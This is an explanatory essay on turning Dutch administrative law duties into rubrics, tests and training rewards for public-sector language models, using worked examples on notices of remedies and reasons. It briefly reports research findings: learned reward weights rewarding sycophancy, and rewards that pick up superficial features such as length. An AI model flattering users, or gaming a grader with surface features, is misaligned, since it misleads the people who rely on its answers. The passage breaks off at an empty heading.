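# Turning administrative law duties into specifications for public sector language models

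## The legal duties and the tools for steering a language model

Administrative law governs how public authorities deal with the people they tax, license, fine and support. It regulates how an authority decides on an application and what the recipient can do about the decision, but it does not set tax rates or benefit levels. In the Netherlands the central statute is the General Administrative Law Act (*Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, or Awb) of 1994. According to *Dutch General Administrative Law Act*, a page from the Dutch competition and consumer authority (ACM), the Awb lays down how all administrative bodies should take decisions.

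Authorities now do part of that work with language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next from patterns in very large amounts of earlier text. *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, the Dutch government's 2025 guidance on the responsible use of generative AI, points out that the Awb applies to these systems as it does to any other computer system an authority uses. It is less clear whether anyone can turn the Awb's duties into a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. A specification has to be exact enough to instruct, test or train a model, but legislators and judges wrote the duties for officials, who could ask a colleague what "proper" means.

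Public bodies have long used computers to make decisions. Adriaansz (2019), in *Algoritmes & besluiten*, cites a rough estimate from 2014 data that computers made 42.6% of initial decisions in the Netherlands. Simple decision trees, which follow fixed yes-or-no rules that someone wrote in advance, had been awarding allowances in bulk for years. Unlike a decision tree, a language model composes the text of the decision letter.

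### What counts as a decision

A decision is an act by which a public authority fixes someone's legal position, for example by granting a permit or refusing a benefit. Article 1:3 of the Awb has the formal version: a written decision of an administrative authority that constitutes a public-law act. Refusing an application for an individual decision counts as well. (Readers who look up the text in English should know that the older translation, Legislationline's *General Administrative Law Act* (2010), has "order" for the Dutch *besluit*, while a newer one from Legislationline has "decision".)

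Classifying an act as a decision has several legal consequences. A decision takes effect only when the authority gives notice of it, and the authority must give reasons for it. The person concerned can usually object, asking the same authority to reconsider, and can then appeal to an administrative court.

Most of the texts an authority writes are not decisions. Information, such as a web page explaining who qualifies for a benefit, does not change anyone's legal position. Advice, in the Awb's sense, comes from an outside person or body whom the law charges with advising on decisions. The authority may rely on such advice, but it must make sure that any investigation behind it was careful, and it must give reasons if it departs from advice that a statute required. A language model does not fit that definition, since it is neither a person nor a body and no statute has given it the task. Its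 output is internal preparation, like the notes, summaries and drafts that have no legal effect until the authority adopts a text and sends it out.

The legal line between a decision and other letters differs from the one a layperson would draw. Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), the Dutch judiciary's weekly digest of administrative case law, reported two rulings in May 2026 by the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. In the first, the municipality of The Hague had written to a woman that it would stop the extra efforts it had been making for her voluntarily. The court held that this letter was not a decision, because it did not change her entitlement to a one-off offer of housing under a decision from April 2021. In the second, an organisation that administers long-term care had written to a woman that she was guilty of fraud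 and announced two measures. The court held that this was not a decision either, because the power to take the measures did not come from a statute made for public administration. The registration of her personal data, for instance, was based on a protocol for financial institutions.

A letter accusing someone of fraud can fall outside the Awb's duty to give reasons, even though a two-line refusal of a parking permit falls under it. Anyone who writes instructions for a drafting tool therefore has to determine first whether the duty applies to the letter being drafted, which can't be judged from the letter's tone or the seriousness of its contents.

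Some rules in the Awb also apply to letters and messages that are not decisions. Article 3:1 extends the rules on care to an authority's other acts, as far as the nature of those acts allows, but it does not extend the rules on reasons. An authority that answers a citizen's question through a chatbot may therefore have to follow the rules on care without having to give reasons.

### Four duties and where they come from

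The duty of proper care applies first, while an authority is preparing a decision. Article 3:2 of the Awb requires the authority to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and of the interests it has to weigh. The official text in Staatsblad (1992), the Dutch government gazette, uses the word "knowledge" (*kennis*). The older English translation uses "information", which is slightly weaker, since an authority can hold information that nobody has read.

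The duty to give reasons is in article 3:46, which reads in translation, "An order shall be based on proper reasons." Under the articles that follow, the authority must state its reasons when it notifies the decision and, if possible, name the statutory provision it relied on. It may omit the reasons if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, but must supply them if an interested party asks within a reasonable time.

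The general norm of equal treatment is in article 1 of the Dutch Constitution, and the Awb's chapter on decisions has no separate article on it. The courts apply the norm as a principle that authorities must treat like cases alike, and unlike cases according to their differences.

Legal certainty is the largely unwritten principle that people must be able to foresee how an authority will apply the law to them, and to rely on it. Hofmann, in *General Principles of EU law and EU administrative law*, sets out the version that the EU's Court of Justice has developed case by case. Rules must be clear and precise, and people must be able to know without ambiguity what their rights and obligations are. Among other things, this means that EU institutions may not apply contradictory rules to people and that, in principle, new rules do not apply retroactively. Hofmann gives the example of a Mr Heinrich,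 whom the authorities at Vienna airport kept off a plane because he had a tennis racquet in his cabin luggage. The list of forbidden articles was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation, and the Court held that nobody could enforce it against him. A closely related principle protects legitimate expectations, which an authority creates by a promise, a statement or a settled practice.

EU law also lists administrative duties in writing. Article 41 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) gives every person a right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. This includes the right to a hearing before an adverse individual measure, the right of access to one's own file, and the administration's obligation to give reasons. Article 41 does not mention proper care by name, but Craig, in *The Right to Good Administration*,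 places the duty to consider a person's case carefully under the word "fairly", partly because an authority can owe that duty even where there is no formal hearing. Craig adds that the same paragraph, read broadly, could also cover non-discrimination and legitimate expectations.

Article 41 addresses only the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union, so a person in dispute with a Dutch municipality cannot invoke it directly. Craig explains that the Court of Justice also treats good administration as a general principle of EU law, which binds the member states when they act within the scope of EU law. The European Commission's *Know your rights* page similarly states that the Charter as a whole applies to national authorities only when they are "implementing EU law". Hofmann's example of such an authority is the customs service in Rotterdam. An officer there who classifies a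 shipment from Brazil is a Dutch civil servant applying EU customs law, and the classification holds throughout the Union. The EU principle therefore binds that officer. It usually does not apply to a municipal official who refuses permission for a dormer window, whose decision is governed by the Awb and the Dutch principles.

English common law, by contrast, imposes no general duty on authorities to give reasons. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) traces this orthodox position to Lord Mustill in *Doody*, a 1993 House of Lords case. The House of Lords nevertheless held in *Doody* that the Home Secretary owed reasons to the applicants, who were serving life sentences. Lord Mustill argued that fairness required this, because a person who may put their case to an authority can seldom do so usefully without knowing what counts against them. The UK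 Supreme Court took the same approach in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* in 2017. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Giving reasons for planning decisions*, Lord Carnwath held that there is still no general duty, but that the circumstances of a decision can create one. Statutes often impose a duty as well. An instruction to give reasons with every decision would therefore be close to a statement of the law in the Netherlands, while in England it would be good practice that sometimes coincides with a legal obligation.

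### Text, process and comparison

Suppose a municipality refuses a woman income support because she earned too much in March. Someone who has only the refusal letter can check whether it gives the ground for refusal, the legal provision, the income limit and her March income. Most of the duty to give reasons concerns features of the text like these.

The letter can pass every one of those checks even if the March figure belongs to somebody else. The duty of proper care covers the process behind the decision, including whether an official looked at the right payslip or asked about a discrepancy. Adriaansz recalls a similar Dutch case, in which the public prosecution service's software could not tell a camper van, or a car with a bicycle rack, from a car towing a trailer. For years people received fines they did not deserve, and better wording would not have helped them.

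Equal treatment concerns how a case is decided relative to other cases. The municipality may have refused the woman support for good reasons and after a careful inquiry, yet granted it to a neighbour with the same income in the same month. Neither her letter nor her file would show this difference.

Legal certainty falls on both sides of the division. A letter can fail because its text leaves the reader unsure what to pay and by when, or because it contradicts something outside the text, such as what the authority promised last year.

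Meeting the duty to give reasons also depends on more than the text of the decision. Another ruling that Rechtspraak reported in May 2026 concerned a gym in an underground car park. The municipality of Huizen had taken enforcement action against the gym because, it said, the gym did not meet the parking standard under permits from 2002 and 2008. The statute forbids breaching a condition of a permit, and the judge found no sign that the owners had breached one. The judge treated this as a defect in the reasons and gave the municipality a chance to repair it. Someone reading the municipality's decision without the permits could easily have found it convincing.

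Lawyers have long examined the process behind a decision as well as the decision itself. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) explain that English administrative law treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and continues into the consequences. They argue that much research on accountable algorithms focuses too narrowly on the model, when problems often start with the purpose an organisation chose or the assumptions it made. They propose keeping records at each stage so that the whole process can be reviewed. Adriaansz reports similar advice from the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State, which in 2018 recommended interpreting the principles of good administration more strictly for digital decisions, especially the principles on reasons and care.

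The type of duty determines what material a grader, the person or model that checks an answer against the criteria, needs. For a duty about text, the letter may be enough. For a duty about process, the grader needs the file and some record of who did what with it. For a duty about comparison, the grader needs other people's cases.

### What authorities use the models for

Authorities have three main uses for language models: drafting decisions, summarising files and answering citizens.

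Replying to a request for documents under the Dutch freedom of information law, the *Woo*, is an example of drafting. The Dutch government expects generative AI to suggest answers to such requests and to help authorities handle them within days. A reply that refuses documents is a decision, so a tool that proposes such a reply is drafting a decision, even if its users think of it as a search aid.

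Summarising happens earlier in the process, when an official asks a model to reduce a four-hundred-page file to the two pages that matter. The closest tool named in the Dutch guidance is sAmmie, the "virtual colleague" of the province of Noord-Brabant, which helps to find information. A summary decides nothing and nobody outside the authority sees it, so its risks are easy to miss. If the official reads only the summary, the authority loses knowledge of whatever the model left out, and article 3:2 concerns the authority's knowledge of the case.

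In the third use, the public receives the model's output directly, for example when a resident asks a municipal chatbot whether a garden shed needs a permit. The Dutch government wants authorities to tell people explicitly that they are using generative AI and always to offer them the option of speaking to a person. The chatbot's answer normally counts as information, although courts have had to consider when such an answer binds the authority.

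The guidance sorts uses by risk. Brainstorming, rewriting text and finding information count as everyday uses with a relatively low impact. Contact with citizens and support for decision-making are in a higher-risk category. The government calls a risk analysis essential for this category and for any use of sensitive personal data. Many summaries will therefore need one, since a benefits file consists mostly of such data. In every category, the government wants some form of human involvement so that the official stays in control.

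### Three ways to steer a model

A finished model already has tendencies from its developer's training. An authority that wants different behaviour, such as refusals that always connect the rule to the facts, can try to get it through instructions, testing or further training.

An instruction is text that the model receives along with the request. It can be a single sentence from an official or several pages that the authority attaches to every request, including the statute and the applicant's file. An authority can write instructions at little expense and change them the same day. Instructions don't change the model itself, however, and it may miss one or follow it only in form. If the authority's standing instructions include a rule of thumb for close cases, it has arguably made a rule that nobody outside the authority can read, similar to Mr Heinrich's annex.

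Testing means giving the model a set of cases and having a grader judge the results, often against a rubric (a list of criteria that may carry different weights). A test does not alter the model, but the authority can use the results to rewrite the instructions, choose another product, or decide not to use the model for that task. An authority learns little about a new version of a model from testing an earlier one. The Dutch government recommends evaluating performance regularly with different prompts and model versions, and warns that models differ in how well they handle Dutch.

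Further training changes the model itself by adjusting the many internal numbers that determine its output. A developer can train it on examples of good letters, which is what fine-tuning usually means. The developer can also score the model's own attempts and use the score as a reward, training the model to produce whatever scores higher. The effect carries over to requests that nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to inspect or undo than a line in an instruction.

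The Dutch government observes that public bodies will in practice mostly use general-purpose models, which they can buy from a supplier and apply to their own field. The buyer then controls the instructions and the tests, while the supplier controls the training. The guidance even advises authorities to switch off data sharing so that suppliers do not train on what officials type in.

An authority can get around this by running an open model on its own machines and training it further. The Dutch government prefers open-source models and finds that the ones an authority can run offline often come close to the large online ones, but it warns of considerable investment in hardware and other things. It mentions fine-tuning an existing model mainly as a way to keep emissions down. An authority can also use the contract to steer the model. When it buys a high-risk application, it will probably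 have to specify the legal limits within which the system must work. The supplier of an off-the-shelf product has to show that the product meets the requirements.

An authority that buys a model therefore usually applies a duty from the Awb by including it in the model's instructions and testing whether the output complies. The duty becomes a training reward only if the supplier chooses to train on it, and the supplier sells the same model to authorities in countries such as England, where the default rule on giving reasons is different.

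## How a legal duty becomes a rubric and then a reward

Testing and training a model both require a score, which the Awb does not provide. Article 3:46 requires "proper reasons" and leaves officials and courts to decide what is proper in each case. Someone has to turn this duty into a rubric before a grader can apply it.

The drafter first chooses a legal test, the provision or line of case law that a court would apply to the letter. The drafter then splits the test into criteria that a grader can check one by one, and either gives each criterion a weight or makes it a gate (a criterion that sets the whole score to zero if the letter fails it). The grader, usually another language model, marks the letter 1 or 0 on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a score. An authority can use the score to test a model before buying it, or to filter drafts so that officials see only those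 above a threshold. A developer can also use the score as the reward in training.

Most of the legal work is choosing the test and splitting it into requirements. If the drafter picks the wrong provision or forgets a requirement, even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will repeat the mistake in every letter it marks.

### An easy case: the notice of remedies

Article 3:45 of the Awb is an easy case in administrative law. When an authority notifies someone of a decision that is open to objection or appeal, it must say so and state who can object or appeal, within what period and to which body. Lawyers call this passage the notice of remedies. For most municipal decisions, the remedy is an objection to the authority that made the decision, and the period is six weeks, starting the day after the authority sends the decision.

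Suppose a municipality's drafting tool writes two versions of the notice for the refusal of a parking permit:

- **Notice A:** "You can object to this refusal. Send your objection to the municipal executive, PO Box 100, within six weeks, counting from the day after we sent you this letter."
- **Notice B:** "If you disagree with this refusal, you can object by writing to the municipal executive, PO Box 100. Please do this as soon as possible. Our staff will gladly help you on 555 0100."

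The statute supplies four criteria. The municipality adds two of its own, plain language and a telephone number, which article 3:45 does not require. For the weights it can borrow from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who gave essential criteria 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. Their formula for the combined score is a weighted average:

R = Σ(wᵢ × cᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here cᵢ is the mark on criterion i, either 0 or 1, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so scores from rubrics of different lengths can be compared.

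| Criterion | Weight | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of objecting | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who can object | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct body | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct period | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Telephone number for help | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | 4.6 in total | 4.3 / 4.6 = 0.93 | 3.6 / 4.6 = 0.78 |

A score of 0.78 looks respectable, yet someone who relies on notice B could write in the eighth week and be too late. Gates prevent this. The gated score multiplies R by the mark on every criterion that the drafter has made a gate:

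R(gated) = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ × R

If the four statutory items are gates, a notice that lacks any of them scores 0. Notice A keeps its 0.93, but notice B drops to 0 because its friendly offer of help no longer makes up for the missing deadline. Gates do not resolve deeper objections to scoring legal requirements by adding them up.

Gates can make training less effective. A developer typically has the model write several answers to the same request and rewards those that score better than the rest. If every answer fails a gate, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that request, even if one answer was nearly right. A developer might therefore train on the weighted score first and add the gates later, or use them only in the final test.

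Article 3:45 loses almost nothing when it is converted into a rubric. Its requirements form a short, closed list, and a grader can check the letter for each item. The authority knows the right answers before anyone starts drafting. The grader also doesn't have to decide how much is enough, as it would with reasons, because a deadline is either correct or not. An authority could even meet this duty without a language model, by pasting in a fixed paragraph and using a few lines of ordinary code to check that it is still there. The rubric is mainly useful when a model rewrites the whole letter, say into simpler Dutch, and may drop "within six weeks".

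The criteria leave out a little of the law. After some public consultation procedures, people skip the objection and appeal straight to the court, so the grader has to know which procedure the authority followed. The criteria also assume that the letter is a decision, which was the point in dispute over the housing letter from The Hague. A score of 0 overstates the legal consequence of omitting the notice, since the refusal remains valid without it. The omission may affect the deadline, however, because article 6:11 excuses a late objection if nobody can reasonably hold the delay against the objector.

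### Training on rubrics

Developers first had success with rewards that a program can check. In mathematics the program compares the model's answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues wanted to extend this to questions without a single right answer. (A checkable reward is the special case of their formula with one criterion of weight 1.)

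They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had a strong language model write a separate rubric for each, usually working from a reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, which the model labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For example, one essential item for a question about a patient with severely acidic blood was to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It wrote sixteen answers to every question, a second model graded them against the rubric, and training pushed the small model towards higher-scoring answers.

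Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the final score. One was the weighted average above, and in the other the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, training on it improved results by up to 31% in relative terms compared with training on marks given without a rubric. They found the fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. This trade-off is awkward for a public authority, because a single mark makes it harder to trace which requirement a letter failed.

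Gunjal and colleagues also tested one generic rubric for all questions, with items such as "response is concise". It did worse because it missed what each question required. A municipality that uses one "good reasons" rubric for both parking permits and income support would probably have the same problem. In an experiment on HealthBench questions, training with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave a score of 32.0%. When the model had a reference answer to write from, the score was 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. For legal rubrics, the closest equivalent to a reference answer might be a decision that was upheld on appeal.

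A grader had to be able to check each rubric item without outside context. The notice of remedies meets this condition, but much of the duty of proper care does not. A drafter can partly solve this by writing facts from the file into the rubric, such as the applicant's income in March, but the rubric's accuracy then depends on how well the drafter read the file.

Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues worked, used the same method to train a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to analyse court cases, with 51 cases for training and 41 for testing. One case concerned whether counting a shop's inventory with proprietary equipment was exempt from sales tax in West Virginia as "electronic data processing". The rubric covered the statute, the facts, the court's core argument and the outcome. Accuracy on the outcome rose from 71.8% to 79.5%, compared with 76.9% for the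 much larger GPT-4.1. The test set was so small that the lead over GPT-4.1 is only about one case. Predicting who won is also a different skill from writing a decision that a court would uphold.

Rubrics can work alongside automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes the two as complementary and reports research in which combining them worked better than using either alone. In the parking permit example, code could compare the period and the address with the authority's records, so a model would only have to judge whether the language is plain.

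### Preferences and written principles

A developer can also train a model without any criteria. People or a grading model see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer fits a reward function r to a large number of such choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

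This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when A's reward is 1 higher, and about 0.88 when it is 2 higher. Because only the difference counts, one notice still wins the comparison even if both omit the deadline. Gunjal and colleagues point out that rewards learned this way tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting.

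Written principles are somewhere between a rubric and a bare preference. The developer writes down how the model should behave, and a grading model judges answers against the document. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is an example that includes some public law. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. (It is now called the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*.) They asked 163 Swiss residents for their opinion of it. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses agreed that chatbots should follow the principle in question.

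For training, a grading model received the entire charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without explanation. The developers used these ratings only for controversial topics, and a general reward model covered the rest. They converted each rating into a reward by comparing it with the ratings of ten other answers to the same question, written by an earlier version of the model. The reward was the share of those ten that the answer equalled or beat. A mediocre answer could therefore receive the full reward if the other ten were no better, whereas a court asks whether a letter meets the legal standard, however poor the alternatives.

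Nobody split the charter into separately scored criteria, and some of its clauses would have been hard to score that way. Clause 2.7 requires reasoning to remain coherent across conversations, but the grader saw one question at a time. Article 6 could cause problems in a municipality because, in fields such as law, it tells the model to prefer general background to advice on a specific case. A resident who asks the municipal chatbot about a garden shed wants advice on that shed. Article 6 also had the lowest agreement in the survey, at 92.6%.

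*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, describes a different use of the charter. A grading model now writes feedback on how an answer could follow the charter more closely. The developers calculate how likely the model would be to write each word of its original answer with this feedback in its input, then train it towards those probabilities without the feedback. Of the two released models, only the one with 8 billion parameters went through this stage. The developers skipped it for the 70-billion-parameter model, which got worse at mathematics in trials. They later traced the problem to inconsistent settings, and after they fixed it, the larger model's score for following the charter rose by 2.4%.

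General preference training had already raised that score by more than 21 points in both models, although its graders judged ordinary qualities such as helpfulness and did not use the charter. Much of the charter score may therefore reflect general answer quality. Similarly, when an authority tests a model for "good reasons", a high score could mostly reflect fluent prose.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, which they refined over several rounds. They wanted the items to cover a broad range of behaviour, because changing the weight of one behaviour can shift others that the rubric leaves out. Each item had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it, so feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft became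 separate items. A grader also had to be able to score every item from the information available. A drafter of legal rubrics could adopt these requirements almost unchanged, for example by scoring "omits a decisive fact" separately from "buries the reader in irrelevant facts".

To set the weights, Gaebler and colleagues had models rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then calculated which weights on 89 of the items best predicted the rankings. Unlike an ordinary preference reward, the result is a list that people can read and change. They found that the weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user already thinks. After they penalised it, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions. They used the score to pick the best answer to each question and fine-tuned the model on those answers, rather than training on the score directly.

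Changing one weight can still have side effects. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful. The weights are also hard to set, because no statute specifies how much a missing deadline matters relative to an unclear sentence. An authority could estimate weights from its officials' preferences, but officials may prefer letters that discourage objections.

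### Taking the reward from the law itself

An early attempt, Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), took the scores from court opinions on US fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who manages another person's affairs to act in that person's interest. Nay selected the 1,000 opinions that discussed breach of this duty most, from more than 18,000 in the preceding five years that mentioned it. A language model then rewrote each opinion as a series of steps, each with a state (the circumstances), an action, and a "legal reward" (the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure). The model discarded opinions that it rated as poor material, which left just over 500, with a median of seven steps each.

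In the test, three models had to predict the reward from the state and the action. Only steps with a positive or negative label counted, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 78%, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 scored 27%. A model could score below half by answering "unsure", which was never correct. These models are now several generations old, and the test's design is more interesting than the scores.

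One weakness of the design is that the model that scored 78% had also written the labels, which paralegals had yet to check. Another is that some labels can be guessed without knowing any law. In Nay's own example, a case about a bank's retirement plan, one action says that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the word "failed" gives away the negative label. Several steps also begin with what the plaintiffs alleged, so a negative label may reflect an accusation rather than a finding. An authority that tried this with Dutch judgments would need neutral descriptions of what officials did, which are hard to extract from a text that a judge wrote to justify a conclusion.

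Nay did not train a model on this data, but proposed "reinforcement learning with legal feedback" as a next step. The approach was attractive partly because courts would supply the judgments instead of paid annotators, who have their own biases and inconsistencies.

A research field has since formed around this idea. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, define legal alignment as research that supports safe and ethical AI by designing systems to operate "in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". One part of the field uses the content of the law as a target for a model's behaviour. Another applies methods of legal interpretation to situations that rule-makers did not foresee, and a third uses legal concepts as blueprints for solving problems of trust and cooperation. Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal alignment from regulation,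 which governs the people and companies that make and use AI. The main argument for legal alignment is legitimacy, since legal rules in a democracy come from a public process, while a developer's specification usually comes from a company. Kolt and colleagues regard legal alignment as a minimum that other approaches can build on.

Turning an Awb duty into a rubric belongs to the part about content, but it does not quite fit there. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the rules that would apply if it were a human actor, for example by not making fraudulent claims when it markets a product. But an ordinary person has no duty to include a notice of remedies in a letter. The authority has that duty, so the specification has to treat the model as if it were an official of a particular body, under a particular statute. Kolt and colleagues list the area of law as a design choice,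 but their examples from public law are criminal, constitutional and international law, and do not include administrative law.

### Starting from an organisation's values

Authorities that evaluate language models may start from something other than the law. In its Grip on LLMs project, the City of Amsterdam started by asking its own people what they valued. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city invited nine internal experts onto an advisory board, and that seven of them returned a questionnaire rating ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the maximum score, and five gave it to factuality. Knowledge of Dutch culture and of the organisation's own data came last. With seven respondents, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would raise that value's average by more than half a point.

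The city also asked users of its internal chatbot similar questions, and 429 replied. They put quality and factuality first by a wide margin and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users, who mostly want to get a task done, may be less aware of the wider risks. The researchers used the survey mainly to check that nothing crucial was missing, and they recommend giving users more influence next time.

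They chose six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy consumption, cost and openness about training data. They based this choice on the board's discussions, the survey, interviews with 18 staff members and a judgement of what was feasible. They then evaluated more than 30 models and published the results in an overview that non-technical readers can understand. No model was best at everything. Higher quality consistently came with higher cost and energy use, while bias was largely independent of both. A model that answered many questions correctly was not necessarily good at indicating when it could not answer correctly.

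The six dimensions are useful for choosing a model, and a city may care about a model's energy use even if no statute requires it to. But they leave out most of what matters for testing the four duties. None of them covers the duty to give reasons. Factuality here means answering objective knowledge questions, and a model can do that well and still write a refusal that never connects the rule to the applicant's income. Text simplification, which the board and the users singled out as an important use, would at most test whether someone can read the reasons. Legal certainty is also missing because no dimension compares an answer with a published policy or an earlier promise.

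The other two duties, equal treatment and proper care, are only partly covered. The board wanted models to respond consistently regardless of a person's gender, religion or origin, and the bias tests check for this. Equal treatment in administrative law also protects two neighbours who are alike in all these respects and have the same income but get different answers. Honesty comes closest to proper care, because a model that admits it lacks information at least alerts the official. Article 3:2 then requires the authority to obtain that information, for example by asking for the missing payslip.

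The outcome also depends on whom a city invites to the board. Samson and colleagues list a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer among its roles, but no lawyer. Someone who starts from the Awb has less freedom, because the deadline in a notice of remedies has to be right even if all 429 chatbot users would prefer a friendlier letter. But the Awb gives no basis for choosing between two lawful models when one uses twice the electricity.

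### Who may see and change the instructions

Much of an authority's specification will probably end up in the model's standing instructions, or prompts. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) objects that teams and vendors often share these prompts informally, even though a default prompt can shift results the way a policy would. Mushkani proposes keeping them in a public repository called Prompt Commons, which records who wrote each prompt, what value it is meant to serve and every later change. A log would link each output to the version of the prompt used to produce it. Prompts can contain personal or sensitive information, so the authority could restrict access to some of the material.

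The repository could run under one of three sets of rules. In the open state, anyone with an account can propose a prompt, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material. In the curated state, a maintainer has to approve each prompt against a published checklist. The veto-enabled state also lets designated organisations block a prompt during a time-limited review.

Mushkani tested this with community groups in a large North American city, who wrote 443 prompts about streets and public space. One model then judged 50 short dilemmas, such as parking against cycling. It chose a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in about half with prompts from the repository. Twelve raters from six social groups scored the acceptability of the answers at an average of 5.5 out of 7 under the veto rules, against 4.4 for the single author. Mushkani presents the pilot as an illustration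 and does not claim a general effect. It used one model and a small set of dilemmas, and a compromise is often no use in an individual decision, where the applicant either qualifies or does not.

For administrative law, the version history may matter more than the compromises. A public repository would let outsiders read any rule of thumb in an authority's prompts. The authority could keep its rubrics there too, so that an applicant's lawyer could look up which criteria applied on the day of the refusal. The veto would need a limit. A residents' group may well have good grounds for blocking a prompt about parking, but neither the group nor the maintainer can remove the deadline for objections from the notice of remedies.

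## Giving reasons

Article 3:45 of the Awb lists what a notice of remedies must contain, so a drafter can copy the list into a rubric. The Awb has no such list for reasons. Article 3:46 requires reasons that are *deugdelijk* ("proper", or "sound"), and article 3:47 requires the authority to state them. An authority can breach either article while obeying the other. It may clearly state a ground that doesn't justify the refusal, or have a good ground in the file but leave it out of the letter.

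### What courts look for

EU law requires an authority to disclose its reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion" by stating the relevant facts, the legal rules and the considerations that decided the matter. According to Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the duty mainly serves to inform the person concerned, who can then challenge the decision, and to enable courts and other authorities to review it. Having to write reasons also helps the official assess the case carefully. The standard is lower for a decision that follows an authority's consistent practice, so the reasons for a routine refusal can be short.

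English courts use a similar test where a duty to give reasons exists. The leading statement is Lord Brown's in *South Bucks District Council v Porter*, a House of Lords planning case from 2004. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must show how the decision-maker resolved the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not mention every consideration. Lord Brown added that they should let a disappointed developer assess the prospects of getting an alternative permission, which is close to requiring that reasons show what the applicant could do next.

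The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Vavilov* in 2019. A registrar had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto because his parents were undercover Russian spies. The court held that a decision must rest on a coherent chain of analysis that the facts and the law justify, and that the registrar's reasons did not justify the registrar's reading of the statute. Officials must address a person's central arguments and explain their decisions more fully when the consequences are severe. Their own reasons must justify the outcome, even if someone else could have justified it.

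US courts apply a related rule from *SEC v Chenery* (1943) and judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit fully from shares they bought during a reorganisation, citing principles it thought courts had laid down. The Supreme Court found no such principles and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for reasons of its own, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision.

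Dutch law is more lenient on this point because, when someone objects, the authority reconsiders the whole decision and can replace poor reasons with better ones before the case reaches a court.

### Eight criteria

These tests overlap enough to combine into one rubric. The reasons must support the outcome, the authority must state them, and the recipient must be able to understand and contest them.

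| Criterion | Main source | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States the ground for refusal | Awb 3:47 | Letter |
| 2. Names the legal provision | Awb 3:47, "if possible" | Letter |
| 3. States the facts that decided the case | EU test | Letter |
| 4. Rule and facts together lead to the outcome | Awb 3:46, *Vavilov* | Letter and text of the rule |
| 5. Stated facts match the file | Awb 3:46 | Letter and file |
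| 6. Answers the applicant's main arguments | *Porter*, *Vavilov* | Letter, application and correspondence |
| 7. Names every ground that would be enough for refusal | No general rule | Letter, file and all the rules that apply |
| 8. Gives the reasons on which the authority acted | *Chenery* | A record of how the authority decided |

In the example where the municipality refused a woman income support because of her March earnings, a grader with only the refusal letter can check the first three criteria, and with the statute it can also check the fourth. To check criterion 6, the grader needs the correspondence. If the woman had written to the municipality that €300 of the money was a friend repaying a loan, a refusal letter that ignored this would look complete to anyone who had not read her message.

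Criteria 1, 3, 4 and 5 could reasonably be gates, since a refusal that fails any of them has either no stated basis or a wrong one. Criterion 2 should not be a gate, because the statute requires it only "if possible". Criterion 6 is harder to set because the law requires an answer only to the main arguments, so the grader first has to decide which those are. A drafter also has to write a separate version for each type of decision, since two sentences may be enough for a parking permit but far too few for withdrawing someone's income.

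### A true reason that does not help

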